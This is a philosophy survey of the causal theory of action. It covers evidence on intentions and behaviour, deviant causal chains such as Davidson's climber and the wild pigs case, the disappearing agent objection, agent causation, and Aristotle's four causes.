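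The change was smaller when people had little control over the behaviour, or when it was the kind they did by habit. For exercise alone, the gap between changes in intention and changes in behaviour seems to be wider. In 2012, Ryan Rhodes and Lindsay Dickau found across 11 experiments that changes in intention of 0.45 went with changes in physical activity of only 0.15.

These figures are much better evidence than surveys, in which people who intend to exercise may also differ from the rest in many other ways. But the treatments don't meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention. A course that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how, or introduce them to people who exercise, and either could make them exercise more even if their intentions had no effect.

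Peter Gollwitzer's if-then plans are a more specific treatment. Someone who already intends to phone her mother adds a plan such as "If I have finished supper, then I will phone." Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer reviewed 642 tests of such plans in a meta-analysis published online in 2024. Effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 across outcomes that included thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The plans worked better when people were highly motivated, used the "if … then …" form, and rehearsed the plan.

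The plan is a lasting state that finishing supper triggers, which fits the idea of a standing cause. The trigger's role also helps to explain why changing people's intentions changes their behaviour only modestly, since many people mean to phone but haven't decided when.

Trials like these can show that people would have acted differently if they had intended something else. They are much weaker evidence about whether an intention is an event in a causal chain. Steward and White can accept every figure, because they agree that people go to the gym *because* they intend to. If engineers compared bridges with and without a structural defect and found that many more of the defective ones collapsed, they would have shown that the defect makes a difference, but not that it was an event that happened just before each bridge fell.

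## When does a mental cause produce an action in the right way?

Even if wants and intentions cause people to move, not every movement they cause is an action. Davidson himself pointed this out in "Freedom to Act" (1973). He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands go slack and the other man falls. The climber never chose to loosen his hold, and he didn't do it intentionally.

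The case is a counterexample to the simplest causal analysis of action:

A bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if the agent's mental states cause it.

This combines two claims, that every intentional action has such causes and that every movement with such causes is an intentional action. The climber whose hands slacken is a counterexample to the second. Requiring that the mental states favour the movement, as a primary reason does, doesn't exclude this case, because the climber's want and belief did favour letting go. Requiring an intention doesn't help either. Mele describes a philosopher who intends to knock over his glass of water to distract his commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass to the floor. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, shows that such cases can be constructed by finding an intention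 that causes an involuntary response and making the response happen to be what the person intended.

Philosophers call these cases deviant causal chains, and causalists have spent fifty years trying to explain what it means to cause a movement "in the right way."

### Wild pigs and an unlucky uncle

In another of Davidson's cases, which he credited to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses badly. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted his victim dead, and his shot led to the death, but he didn't kill him intentionally.

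The loosening of the climber's grip was not intentional under any description, so by Davidson's own test it was not an action. The gunman, however, intentionally pulled the trigger and shot at his victim, and the causal chain became deviant only after he had acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the climber's case primary deviance and the gunman's secondary deviance. The climber's case shows that, on a causal theory, something that is not an action may count as one. The gunman's case shows that an accidental result of a real action may count as intentional.

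Roderick Chisholm had published a similar case in 1966. A man wants to kill his uncle, and this agitates him so much that he drives recklessly and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Unlike the gunman, the nephew wasn't trying to kill anyone when he hit his victim, though he was driving on purpose. His wish to kill his uncle affected how he drove, but it wasn't his reason for driving that way.

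Whether the chain goes wrong inside the body or outside it is a poor test for telling cases like the climber's from cases like the gunman's. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, cites a case of Ralf Stoecker's that shows why. A man tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a drug that does nothing. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, which cures the nausea. The whole chain runs through his body, but his case belongs with the gunman's, because he did inject himself on purpose.

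Sometimes no link in the causal chain is faulty. Suppose Mary has to get an envelope to a lawyer. She gives it to a woman in the lobby whom she takes for the lawyer's secretary, but the woman is the lawyer. Mary hands over the envelope as she intends and it reaches the right person, but only because of her mistake. Mele calls such cases "tertiary waywardness".

### An intention with nothing in between

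In the climber's case, fright comes between the want and the loosening of his grip. Mele proposed in 1992 that acquiring the intention must be the *proximate* cause of what the person does, with no other event in between. This condition excludes both the climber's case and that of the philosopher with the glass.

But nerve signals always come between an intention and the movement of an arm. Myles Brand, who made a similar proposal in 1984, therefore required only that nothing come between the mental cause and the *start* of the bodily process. John Bishop doubts that even this makes sense, because there may be no next event after a given event, just as there is no next point after a given point on a line. Keil objects that the requirement excludes many clear cases of intentional action. For example, a sprinter's intention to win may make her nervous, and her nervousness may help her off the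 blocks, but she still starts on purpose.

The proposal also has trouble when the fright comes later. Suppose the climber's intention sends the usual signals to his muscles and his fingers begin to open. Feeling them open unnerves him, and his grip gives way. Mele discussed this variant in 2003 and denied that the climber performs the action of dropping his partner, because the loosening doesn't directly continue the movement he began. He also imagined agents whose motor systems shut down whenever anything interferes with normal guidance. The problem would never arise for them, but Mele left open whether humans are like that.

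None of this helps with the wild pigs, since the gunman's intention moved his finger in the ordinary way.

### Following the plan

A better approach to the gunman's case is to compare what happened with what he had in mind. Jerome Shaffer proposed in 1968 that someone who needs a means to her end brings about the end intentionally only if she also brings about the means intentionally. The stampede killed the victim, and the gunman didn't cause it intentionally. Mele and Paul Moser require, roughly, that the whole course of events follow the agent's plan. Di Nucci cites their 1994 paper as an example of a full set of necessary and sufficient conditions, which Davidson never offered.

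The plan condition handles the cases of the pigs and the uncle but not the climber's. If the climber planned only to open his hands and let the other man drop, events followed his plan. He had no expectations about what would make his hands open, so their opening from fright didn't depart from the plan.

It is also hard to say how closely events must follow the plan, since hardly anything happens exactly as we expect. In Carl Ginet's example, a footballer shoots at the goal and the goalkeeper deflects the ball slightly, but it still goes in. The footballer didn't plan the deflection, but he surely scored on purpose. Ginet says only that the agent mustn't be too lucky. Christoph Lumer proposes asking whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if he had known about the complication. The footballer would have, so by this test he scored intentionally. But the gunman might also have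 fired if he had known that his shot would send the pigs over his victim, and it still wouldn't follow that he killed the man intentionally, since he knew nothing about the pigs.

### Would a different intention have moved the hand differently?

Christopher Peacocke (1979) and Bishop (1989) require the movement to be sensitive to what the agent intends. If the climber had intended to loosen only his left hand, only that hand should have loosened. But his fright would have loosened both hands whatever he had intended. He also would not have opened his hands differently if the rope had been sticky, or stopped if he had noticed that a safety latch still held the rope to his hips.

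This explains the climber's case better than the ban on intervening events does. Any number of events can come between his intention and the movement of his hands, as long as they transmit what he intends. The sprinter's nervousness may speed up her start, but where she runs still depends on where she intends to run.

The gunman passes this test, because his finger moved just as he intended. A causalist could extend the test to results. If the gunman had wanted to kill someone else and had missed as badly, the pigs would still have trampled the same man, so the death was not sensitive to his intention.

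Keil objects that Davidson can't use a sensitivity condition. For Davidson, one event causes another however we describe them, but sensitivity depends on the content of the intention. This is a problem for Davidson's version of the theory, but not for causalists who follow Lewis or Woodward and explain causation by what would have happened otherwise.

### Someone else in the chain

Peacocke describes a case that seems to defeat the sensitivity condition. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from his brain and then stimulates his nerves so that his body moves just as he intended. If the patient had intended a different movement, the neurophysiologist would have produced that one. The movement is therefore sensitive to the patient's intention, but Peacocke denies that it is the patient's action, because an agent must originate his own actions. Peacocke adds the condition that the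 causal chain must not run through another person's intentions.

Bishop replies with the case of an assistant who holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The causal chain from the patient's intention to his arm's movement runs through the assistant's intentional action. But when the patient's arm goes up as he intended, he has surely raised it. So Peacocke's condition excludes some cases that are actions.

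Bishop thinks the difference lies in feedback. We usually adjust our movements as we make them, using information about where our limbs are. On his definition, Mary's raising her arm is a basic intentional action if and only if:

1. She has a basic intention to raise it.
2. Her having this intention causes her to produce the matching behaviour.
3. The mechanism that connects them is sensitive to the content of her intention.
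4. If the mechanism involves feedback, the signal goes back to her own central mental processes, if it goes to anyone's.

When the assistant holds the wires, the signals from the patient's arm still reach the patient's brain, whereas the neurophysiologist monitors the movement herself.

*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues that this doesn't solve the problem. The neurophysiologist could pass the feedback on to the patient, just as she passes his intentions on to his muscles. Both brains would then receive it, but the movement would be no more the patient's own than before. The feedback could also be misleading. Someone deceived by mirrors and fake images could try to control her arm while watching something else, and the arm could by luck move as she intended. This case also satisfies Bishop's conditions, unless he adds that the feedback must come from the movement itself.

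A causal chain can pass outside the body and still produce an action in the right way. The signals of the paralysed man in Noel's study went through a computer, and it still seems natural to say that he moved his hand. The neurophysiologist's case is different because she decides each time whether to produce the movement. The assistant could also refuse, by dropping the wires, but while he holds them he doesn't choose which signals get through. A causalist may be able to use this difference, but has to explain why another person's decisions matter when a computer's operations don't. Alternatively, the causalist could accept that the neurophysiologist's patient acts. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* rejects this reply because strong intuitions count against it.

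### Guidance and control

Harry Frankfurt argued against causalists in 1978 that a movement is an action because the person guides it while it is happening, not because of what came before it. In his example of deviant causation, a man at a party intends to spill his drink as a signal to his confederates, but his anxiety about this makes his hand tremble, and the drink spills. The man isn't guiding his hand while it trembles. Guidance doesn't require constant intervention, however. A driver coasting downhill, content with his speed and direction, is still guiding the car if he is ready to brake or steer when he needs to.

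Frankfurt meant this as a criticism of causal theories, but causalists have adopted it. Kieran Setiya says that in a basic action the agent's desire causes the behaviour and continues to guide it towards its object. This requirement excludes the climber whose fright comes late, since he stops guiding his fingers when his grip gives way. It also suits actions such as Mary's crossing a street, which her intention has to sustain until she reaches the other side.

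People can't guide everything they do intentionally through to its end. John Searle required the content of the intention to stay effective throughout, but Keil replies that a gunman can do nothing to keep his intention effective once the bullet has left the gun. If he had to guide events until the victim died, nobody could intentionally kill anyone with a rifle. So we still need something like the plan condition, which requires the death to come about roughly as the agent planned, to rule out the case where the shot misses but stampedes wild pigs that trample the victim.

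Another difficulty is that guiding a movement seems to be something an agent *does*. If so, we have explained one action by another. Bishop himself insists that a causal analysis mustn't mention actions, agent causation or exercises of control.

Shepherd's *The Shape of Agency* (2021) offers an account of control that may avoid this circle. Engineers and biologists already talk about control in systems that aren't agents, when they can model a system as having goals and processes that drive it towards them. According to Shepherd, an agent has control over her behaviour if, because of how she is constituted, it repeatedly and flexibly matches her plans in suitable circumstances. Roughly, causation is non-deviant when such an agent behaves normally in carrying out a plan. To act intentionally is then to exercise enough control in bringing one's behaviour close to a good plan.

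On this account, whether a single movement is intentional depends on how the agent would do in many other attempts. Shepherd gives the example of basketball players. For them, making 40 per cent of their three-point shots in games is excellent, and they should make about 80 out of 100 in practice. They can do this from day to day and adjust to the conditions they find. But if we put the climber back on the rope many times, with a heavier partner or a plan to let go only at a signal, his fright wouldn't keep producing the result he planned.

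A good marksman also misses occasionally. If he misses and pigs then trample his victim, the death isn't intentional, even though he has plenty of control over his shooting. The natural reply is that a result is intentional only if it comes about by the route that usually makes his behaviour match his plans, and trampling by pigs isn't that route. This seems right, and it treats the climber and the gunman alike.

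The neurophysiologist case is harder for Shepherd's account. If she is always willing to help, her patient's movements will repeatedly and flexibly match his plans. Whether he has control then depends on whether the suitable circumstances include ones in which she refuses. Beginners are also a problem. Someone who makes one shot in fifty may seem to have scored on purpose when one goes in, and "enough control" is too imprecise to settle whether they did. Shepherd can accept some of these problems because he is building a useful concept, which may depart from ordinary usage. But he also relies on an intuitive distinction between states of the agent and states of her sub-systems, such as her early visual system. Shepherd presents his account as an answer to those who think causalists can't explain non-deviant causation. It is the best of these repairs, though he describes his view of agency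 as "not exactly reductionist".

### Davidson's despair

Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause actions if they are to rationalise them, and he thought nobody would ever do it. If we could list every condition that a causal chain must meet, we could say that whenever those conditions hold, someone performs an intentional action of a certain type. Davidson thought this would be a strict law about the mental, which his anomalous monism rules out. He held that we talk of causes in explaining actions precisely because we lack such laws.

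This argument is weaker than it looks, because an analysis could identify which movements are actions, once they have happened, by how they came about, without implying that anyone with a certain want will act on it. Such an analysis would conflict with anomalous monism only if it described the right causal route in purely physical terms.

Some causalists hoped for a physical description. Alvin Goldman said in 1970 that it was unfair to expect philosophers to describe how wants characteristically cause actions, because that would take a great deal of neurophysiology. Keil answers that there is no distinction in nature between right and wrong routes, just as there is none between a medicine's effects and its side effects. We call something a side effect because we didn't want it. Physiologists might find that all unnerved climbers have something in common, but someone would first have to tell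 them which climbers to examine. They would find nothing unusual in the gunman's body.

Keil therefore asks what deviant chains deviate *from*, and answers that it is the course of events that would have fitted the intention as the agent specifies it in retrospect. The stampede doesn't strictly deviate from the gunman's plan, because he never considered the pigs and so didn't plan to avoid them. Keil compares plans to novels. Flaubert doesn't tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about it, whereas any real woman either has one or doesn't. Plans have similar blanks, which actual events fill in. Only afterwards can the gunman say that he didn't mean to do it *like that*.

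Keil thinks this counts against causalism, since what the gunman says afterwards can't have caused him to fire. But Keil also has to explain why the gunman can't say whatever suits him. He answers that the gunman's state of mind before he fired already settled what he would have said if someone who knew the future had asked him about the pigs. If so, the relevant fact about the gunman existed before the shot, and a causalist can use it too. A worse problem is that the gunman might have said he didn't mind how his victim died. Keil himself denies that accepting whatever works makes the result intentional, so the agent's answer can't be what distinguishes intentional results from unintentional ones.

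David Horst goes further in "Actions and Accidents" (2015). When someone acts intentionally, it is no accident that she is doing what she intends. Horst argues that the causal theory is poorly suited to explain this, and proposes that an intention is a special kind of cause, one that essentially represents its effect. Paul describes the thought behind such views. For a causalist, what an intention represents is independent of its power to cause anything. Someone can imagine building a squirrel house without intending to, and what she imagines could happen without an intention causing it. Critics infer that a causalist can only add further conditions to elements that may still coincide by accident. They suspect that "in the right way" just means "in the way that intentions cause movements when people act", which would make the analysis circular.

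The repairs so far give some support to this suspicion, because "guidance" and "control" tend to presuppose an agent. But a match between two distinct things need not be accidental. Engineers can explain why a thermostat's setting usually matches the room's temperature without assuming that the thermostat acts. Sensitivity and repeated success explain a good deal about the climber in the same way. The critics have shown that no analysis so far is complete, but not that every analysis must be circular.

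### Do the causalists' rivals do better?

Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, argues that anyone who explains actions by goals has the same problem. Robyn wants to move her cat from the windowsill and intends to wave her hand at it. The cat lashes out when moved against its will, and the thought of this makes Robyn's hand shake, which scares the cat off. Barry says Robyn's goal explains what happened, but not in the right way. A non-causalist can fairly reply that Robyn's hand didn't shake *in order to* move the cat, so her goal doesn't explain the shaking at all. Barry concedes this case may not trouble Ginet or George Wilson, who require Robyn to intend, of that very movement, that it move the cat.

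His case of Andy, a terrible basketball player, is more awkward for non-causalists. Andy throws the ball wildly, intending that very throw to score. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits the switch of a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. Andy threw the ball in order to score, as Ginet's account implies, but he didn't score intentionally, and his goal doesn't explain why not. So non-causalists have some reply to climber cases, but they need an account of unplanned results as much as causalists do.

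Followers of Anscombe claim that an action is intentional because the agent has practical knowledge of it, and that this rules out deviance. Paul replies that such knowledge also covers foreseen side effects. If Mary practises the trumpet at midnight, she knows that she is playing scales and that she is keeping her neighbour awake, but she doesn't intend to keep him awake. A causalist can say that her intention was only to play scales. Paul thinks Anscombe's followers will find it harder to exclude what Mary merely foresees, and calls this problem deviant *formal* causation. They may answer that Mary knows of her playing as a step towards her end, but doesn't know of the neighbour's trouble in that way. Whether or not this answer works, they too have to say which relation between thought and action is the right one.

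How much the missing analysis matters depends on what the causalist claims. Wilson thinks deviance is a sign of a "global breakdown" in the project of reducing action to something else. Barry replies that causalists needn't attempt a reduction and that, like Davidson, they can hold that reasons explain actions by causing them without defining action.

Perception raises a similar problem. David Lewis described someone whose surroundings cause him to have a hallucination that happens to match the scene in front of him, yet he doesn't see the scene. Philosophers haven't agreed on how a scene must cause an experience for someone to see it, but few conclude that seeing doesn't involve causation. Deviant chains give no better grounds for concluding that acting for a reason doesn't involve causation.

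Cases like the climber's do weaken Davidson's challenge to non-causalists to explain the "because" in "She phoned because it was her mother's birthday". The climber had a reason to let go, and that reason caused his hands to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason. So causation alone doesn't explain the "because" either, and Davidson can't dismiss a rival account merely because it leaves part of that "because" unanalysed.

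## Does the causal account leave out the agent?

Some philosophers think causalists were bound to resort to guidance and control, because the causal account describes what goes on inside a person but leaves out the person. They call this the problem of the disappearing agent, a name that covers two complaints. Velleman's is that the account leaves out human action at its best, and Hornsby's is that it leaves out action altogether.

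### "It was my resentment speaking"

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman imagines a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him to sharper and sharper replies, and they part in anger. Later he realises that grievances had built up over weeks and led him to decide to end the friendship, and that this decision made his remarks hurtful. His desires caused the decision and the decision caused what he said, as in the standard story. Yet he may feel that it was his resentment speaking, and that the decision arose in him without his making it.

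Velleman concludes that in the standard story "the person serves merely as the arena for these events". But Clarke points out in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and “Disappearing Agents”* that Velleman grants the story gives sufficient conditions for action. Velleman thinks it lacks the agent's part in "full-blooded" human action.

The idea that people can disown their motives comes from Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). An addict wants to take a drug and also wants not to take it. If he is an unwilling addict, he also wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and thinks the addict identifies with the desire to abstain by having it. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that the desire that moved him wasn't truly his own. Frankfurt calls someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him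 a "wanton", and thinks that a wanton acts but is not a person.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire. Someone may wish to be rid of her taste for wine, and then suspect that this wish comes only from her strict upbringing. If she can disown the second-order desire too, adding a third-order desire doesn't solve the problem, because she could disown that one as well.

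Velleman therefore looks for a motive that nobody can disown, and proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When a person weighs two motives, this desire adds its force to whichever seems to give her the stronger reason. We ordinarily say that the person herself does this when she sides with one motive over the other. To disown the desire, she would have to ask whether she had good reason to go along with it, and asking this would already be acting from it. Velleman concludes that the desire plays the agent's role, so when it causes something, we can say that the agent caused it.

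Bratman agrees that the standard story doesn't explain self-government, but he thinks the solution needn't be something we can't disown. He extends his account of intentions as plans to what he calls self-governing policies, which concern how much weight to give one's desires in deliberation. For example, a man who often wants revenge may have a policy of not treating that desire as a reason for anything. He can reconsider the policy, but while he has it, it determines where he stands. Bratman thinks it has this authority because such policies connect what a person does at different times, and these connections are much of what makes him one person over the years.

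Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, doubts that many people have such policies. A considerate person responds to other people's feelings, but she needn't have a policy of treating their feelings as reasons and of doing so because of that very policy. If she had a policy, it would more likely be "Be considerate". Hornsby also finds it odd to think that self-determination switches on whenever a policy of the right kind causes an action.

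Her example in *Agency and Alienation*, another 2004 paper, is a woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper before catching the bus. She expresses no deep values and deliberates very little, but her agency is not defective. Velleman contrasts defective action with action at its best, and most of what people do is neither.

Mele defends the standard story more directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that agents deliberate, decide and act, while desires do none of these things, so a desire can play the agent's role only metaphorically. For Mele, a human agent is just a human being who acts. The man who quarrelled with his friend took part in the quarrel, though he didn't fully understand what he was doing. Mele suggests that Velleman has found a "shrinking" agent, not a missing one. The standard theory is an account of what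 it is to act intentionally, and does not also have to explain self-control or wholeheartedness, which others can do.

This seems right as a reply to Velleman. If the man hadn't taken part in the quarrel, he would have nothing to apologise for. Frankfurt's and Bratman's states may still help explain self-government, but the standard story can be an account of action without them.

Hornsby agrees with Mele that no single state of mind marks off the best kind of agency, and that an agent is a human being who acts. But unlike him, she concludes that if the standard story leaves out the agent in any case, it does so in every case. She thinks it would be strange if the story were adequate for people who are depressed or weak-willed and failed only for everyone else. To understand someone as weak-willed, we have to see her as a person with a capacity for self-control that she is failing to exercise.

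### Can events add up to someone's doing something?

Thomas Nagel raised the more general worry in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). If we look at the world from outside, as a succession of events that other events cause or that nothing causes, then whatever a person does becomes part of a larger course of events that nobody does. Nagel thought that this threatened our belief that we are agents at all. Hornsby thinks the fault lies in the picture. Her argument, applied to Mary's putting a cup on the table, runs roughly as follows:

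1. In acting, Mary brings something about, namely that the cup is on the table.
2. What brings this about is Mary herself, a human being who is able to move her arm.
3. The standard story contains only states and events, each of which causes the next.
4. No series of states and events, however long or complicated, amounts to a person's bringing something about.
5. So the standard story is not a story of anyone's acting.

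If the argument is sound, adding Velleman's special desire to the series is "too little too late". It is too little because whole human beings act, not things in their minds, and too late because human beings are already involved in everything that leads up to their actions.

Causalists can accept the first two premises. They may object to the third on the grounds that the states in question are *Mary's* wanting and *Mary's* believing, so the account already includes her. Hornsby answers that naming her isn't enough, because the account attributes all the causation to her wanting and believing and leaves out her exercise of a capacity to move things. The dispute is therefore about the fourth premise.

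Hornsby supports it with a thought experiment about Jane, who learns all about electrochemical impulses and neural transmission from an account that never mentions an organism. Jane's teachers say she now knows everything that happens when a man moves his arm at will. She can understand how the arm comes to move, but can't find any event in the account that is *someone's moving it*. For Hornsby, Jane is in the same position as Hume, who looked inside the body and found no power to move an arm.

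But Jane would find no people in any account that doesn't mention them. She also wouldn't find a goal being scored in a description of the molecules in a football stadium, but it doesn't follow that scoring is anything more than what the players and the ball do under the rules. Likewise, Mary's moving her arm may consist in events that Jane's account describes without identifying whose they are or what action they make up.

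Causalists answer by reducing the agent's role to the causal roles of her mental states and events, which is how Markus Schlosser describes the standard theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, Mary isn't a bystander when her intention moves her arm, because her intention's moving it in the right way is her moving it. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Agency* add that the theory can be a claim about what an agent's acting consists in, rather than about what the word "agent" means, and that we may refine this claim as we learn more about the mind.

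Clarke distinguishes a stronger and a weaker form of this claim. When water dissolves sugar, we say that the water caused the sugar to dissolve. We might analyse all such statements like this:

Substance *s* caused event *e*₂ just in case there was some event *e*₁ such that *e*₁ involved *s* and *e*₁ caused *e*₂.

For a person to act, it isn't enough that an event involving her causes something. If someone pushes Mary into a vase, an event involving Mary breaks it, but she hasn't done anything. Requiring the event to be a suitable desire or intention doesn't solve the problem, because a desire or intention can cause the result through a deviant causal chain, without her acting.

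The weaker claim is that every case of a person's acting is *realised* in causation by states or events. Each case consists in some process of that kind, but the processes may differ from case to case, so there may be no general formula for them. This claim can be true even if nobody ever solves the problem of deviance, so causalists' failure to analyse action doesn't prove Hornsby's fourth premise, though it doesn't count against the premise either. Clarke thinks any grounds for claiming realisation would have to come from a general theory of causation.

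Hornsby also appeals to people who do something intentionally without moving. A woman who wants revenge on a producer might spoil the show by drugging the leading actor or by not turning up, and the explanation is the same either way. In a 2010 paper, Clarke answered a similar objection by arguing that someone who intentionally omits to act usually has an intention not to act, and that this intention plays an important causal role. This is a good reply to the charge that mental causes have no place in such cases, but it doesn't save the claim that every intentional action is a bodily movement. Causalists would do better to give up that claim.

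*The Disappearing Agent and the Phenomenology of Agency* (2024) raises a version of the objection against a simple causal theory, on which mental states start a movement but neither sustain nor guide it. The paper doubts that any philosopher holds this theory. Causalists who require mental states to guide the movement avoid this criticism but not Hornsby's, because she would say that guidance by an intention is not guidance by a person.

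Hornsby replaces the standard story with an account she admits is circular. Someone raises her arm intentionally if and only if she tries to raise it and in doing so exercises her capacity to raise it, so that her arm rises because she tries. In a case like Peacocke's, the neuroscientist pre-empts the patient's capacity, so the account rightly implies that the patient doesn't act intentionally. But a causalist will want to know what exercising the capacity consists in, and Hornsby doesn't think she has to say.

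She has a stronger point about explanation. We have to know what Mary did before we can ask why she did it, and knowing what she did already involves knowing what she brought about. Mary's desires and beliefs explain why she brought it about, but not what she brought about. This shows that we couldn't replace our ordinary talk of people doing things with talk of states and events, though a person's doing something might still consist in nothing more than states and events.

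### The agent as cause

Someone who accepts Hornsby's fourth premise may conclude that the agent herself is a cause, in addition to any events inside her. Chisholm gave a well-known version of this view in "Human Freedom and the Self" (1964). He took an example from Aristotle, in which a man's hand moves a staff and the staff moves a stone. The staff's moving causes the stone's moving, and Chisholm calls this causation of one event by another *transeunt* causation. The causes trace back to an event in the man's brain, and Chisholm says that the man, not any further event, caused that one. He calls this *immanent* causation and says it makes each of us, when we act, a "prime mover unmoved".

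Hume would have objected that the man knows nothing about his brain. Chisholm answers that we make many things happen without knowing about them, as when we disturb the air by picking something up. He also follows Reid in thinking that we get our idea of a cause from our own agency.

Like Chisholm, Derk Pereboom is concerned with free will in his more recent version of the disappearing agent objection. He imagines a woman whose moral and prudential motives are equally strong. If only earlier events cause her decision, and they make it just 50 per cent likely, then nothing settles whether she will make it. He infers that she doesn't control the decision enough to deserve blame for it, and that she could have that control only if she caused the decision as a substance. *Reductionism, Agency and Free Will* argues for agent causation on similar grounds, against event-causalists who reply that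 the agent need only identify with the states that cause her decision. Clarke answers more simply that the woman settles the matter by deciding. Anyone who grants that she makes the decision has no reason to look for something else that settles it.

Hornsby also believes that agents are causes, but she thinks Chisholm's successors are wrong about their causal role. Richard Taylor, for instance, argued in *Action and Purpose* (1966) that since I make something happen when I act, no event distinct from me can be the real cause of my act. Hornsby replies, much as Alvarez and Hyman would, that he confuses what I make happen with my making it happen. On her view, an agent doesn't have to intervene in a chain of events from outside, as Chisholm's prime mover seems to.

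Mayr, in *Understanding Human Agency* (2011), tries to make the agent's causal role less mysterious by treating it as an instance of something common in nature. On his view, people bring about changes by exercising their powers, as acids and magnets do, though people's powers are more complicated. In "Agent Causation as a Solution to the Problem of Action" (2017), Michael Brent defends agent causation without appealing to free will. He argues that while someone is performing a bodily action, she herself plays an irreducible part in bringing about, sustaining and controlling her movements. This account suits an action such as crossing a street better than Chisholm's does, since Chisholm's agent seems to have nothing left to do once she has caused the event in her brain.

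### Why at six o'clock?

In a 1934 lecture, C. D. Broad objected that an event happens at a particular time, so its cause must include something that also occurs at a particular time. A person exists for years, so if Mary herself causes her hand to reach for the phone at six, her existence doesn't explain why it didn't happen at five.

Mayr's comparison of agents with other substances helps explain the timing of actions. Water that has been in a cup for an hour dissolves sugar at noon because someone drops the sugar in then. The water dissolves the sugar, and the dropping explains when this happens. Similarly, Mary may cause her hand to move, while the striking of the clock explains why she does so at six. Causalists cannot easily object to this, because Mary's *want* had also lasted all afternoon, and they too had to appeal to a trigger.

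The comparison raises a problem, however. If the clock's striking made Mary reach for the phone in the way that dropping sugar in water makes it dissolve, she is hardly the unmoved mover that Chisholm wanted. If it didn't, there may be no explanation of why she moved then and not a minute later. A believer in agent causation can accept this and say that Mary's reasons explain why she phoned that evening, and that not every detail of timing needs a cause that guarantees it.

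### Does "the agent caused it" explain anything?

In "Agency" (1971), Davidson poses a dilemma for agent causation. Suppose Mary moves her finger, but not by doing something else, and we say that she caused this action. Her causing it either is a further event or isn't. If it is a further event and also an action, she must have caused it too, and a regress begins. If it is a further event but not an action, we have a causing that isn't a doing, which is obscure. If it isn't a further event, saying that she caused the action only means that it was her action, which we already knew.

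The dilemma is serious for anyone who says that agents cause their actions. It has less force against Hornsby, or Alvarez and Hyman, who say that Mary causes only her finger's moving and whatever follows from that. "Mary caused the light to go on" is informative, since the wiring might have caused it instead.

The statement still doesn't explain why Mary acted, but it isn't meant to, since Hornsby leaves that to Mary's reasons. Schlosser's related objection is harder to answer. He argues that naming the agent as a cause doesn't explain what her control over an action consists in. Brent says that she controls her movements throughout, but if her control is irreducible, he can't say what it consists in. A causalist can at least try to, by describing how a movement depends on what the agent intends, and believers in agent causation need every such attempt to fail.

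### Which kind of causation comes first?

The remaining objection is that substance causation reduces to event causation. A wrecking ball knocks down a wall because it is heavy and moving fast, and a light or stationary ball wouldn't have. So it seems that the ball's being heavy and moving fast causes the wall to fall, and that "the ball" is shorthand for this. In the same way, "Mary" would be shorthand for her wanting and intending.

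The natural reply is that the ball's weight and speed explain why it was *able* to knock down the wall. They didn't knock it down themselves. E. J. Lowe, in *Personal Agency* (2008), turns the objection round and says that all causation is fundamentally by substances. On his view, the ball's hitting the wall caused the wall to collapse only in the sense that the ball, by hitting it, knocked it down. Nothing in the formula that links the two kinds of causation settles which of them is prior, since "just in case" works in both directions. Clarke also quotes Hyman's suggestion that each depends on the other, because events are causes only by being part of what agents do, and agents exercise their powers only by way of events. ("Agents" here includes things like wrecking balls.)

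If Lowe or Hyman is right, causalists can't say that a person's acting is realised in causation by events, because realisation is a one-way dependence. Clarke notes that more philosophers now take fundamental substance causation seriously, often for reasons unrelated to human action. So it is no longer fair to dismiss the idea as an invention to save free will.

But Lowe's view gives people the same causal role as wrecking balls. A sleeper whose arm jerks and knocks over a lamp is a substance, just as Mary is. If substances are the fundamental causes, the sleeper causes the lamp to fall as fundamentally as Mary causes the light to go on. Only Mary acts, so a defender of substance causation still has to say what power she exercises that the sleeper doesn't.

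## How did Aristotle explain action by potentiality and ends?

Aristotle held that people have powers of a kind that inanimate objects lack, and that their desires and choices determine how they use these powers. He wrote in the fourth century BC and left no separate treatise on action. His views are spread across works on physics, metaphysics, animals and ethics, so his explanation of action draws on his ideas about physical things such as bricks, bronze and fire. Reece, in *Aristotle’s Four Causes of Action*, reports that most interpreters credit Aristotle with the standard causalist view, on which an attitude of the right sort causes a bodily movement. But the Greek word translated as "cause" has a much broader meaning than "cause" has in Hume or Davidson.

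### A builder and his house

In *Physics*, Aristotle distinguishes four ways of explaining why something is as it is, traditionally called the material, formal, efficient and final causes. The material cause of a house is the bricks it is made from, which persist in it. Its formal cause is the arrangement that makes the bricks a house rather than a heap. Its efficient cause, the closest of the four to what philosophers now mean by a cause, is the builder, who is the source of the change. Its final cause is shelter, which is what the house is for.

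Aristotle illustrates final causes with an action. If someone asks why a man is walking about, we answer "To be healthy", and we think we have given the cause. Other means to that end, such as drugs or surgical instruments, are also for the sake of health.

An end and an efficient cause can both explain the same change. Aristotle observes that hard work and fitness cause each other, but the explanation isn't circular because they are causes in different ways. Work is the origin of the change, and fitness is its end.

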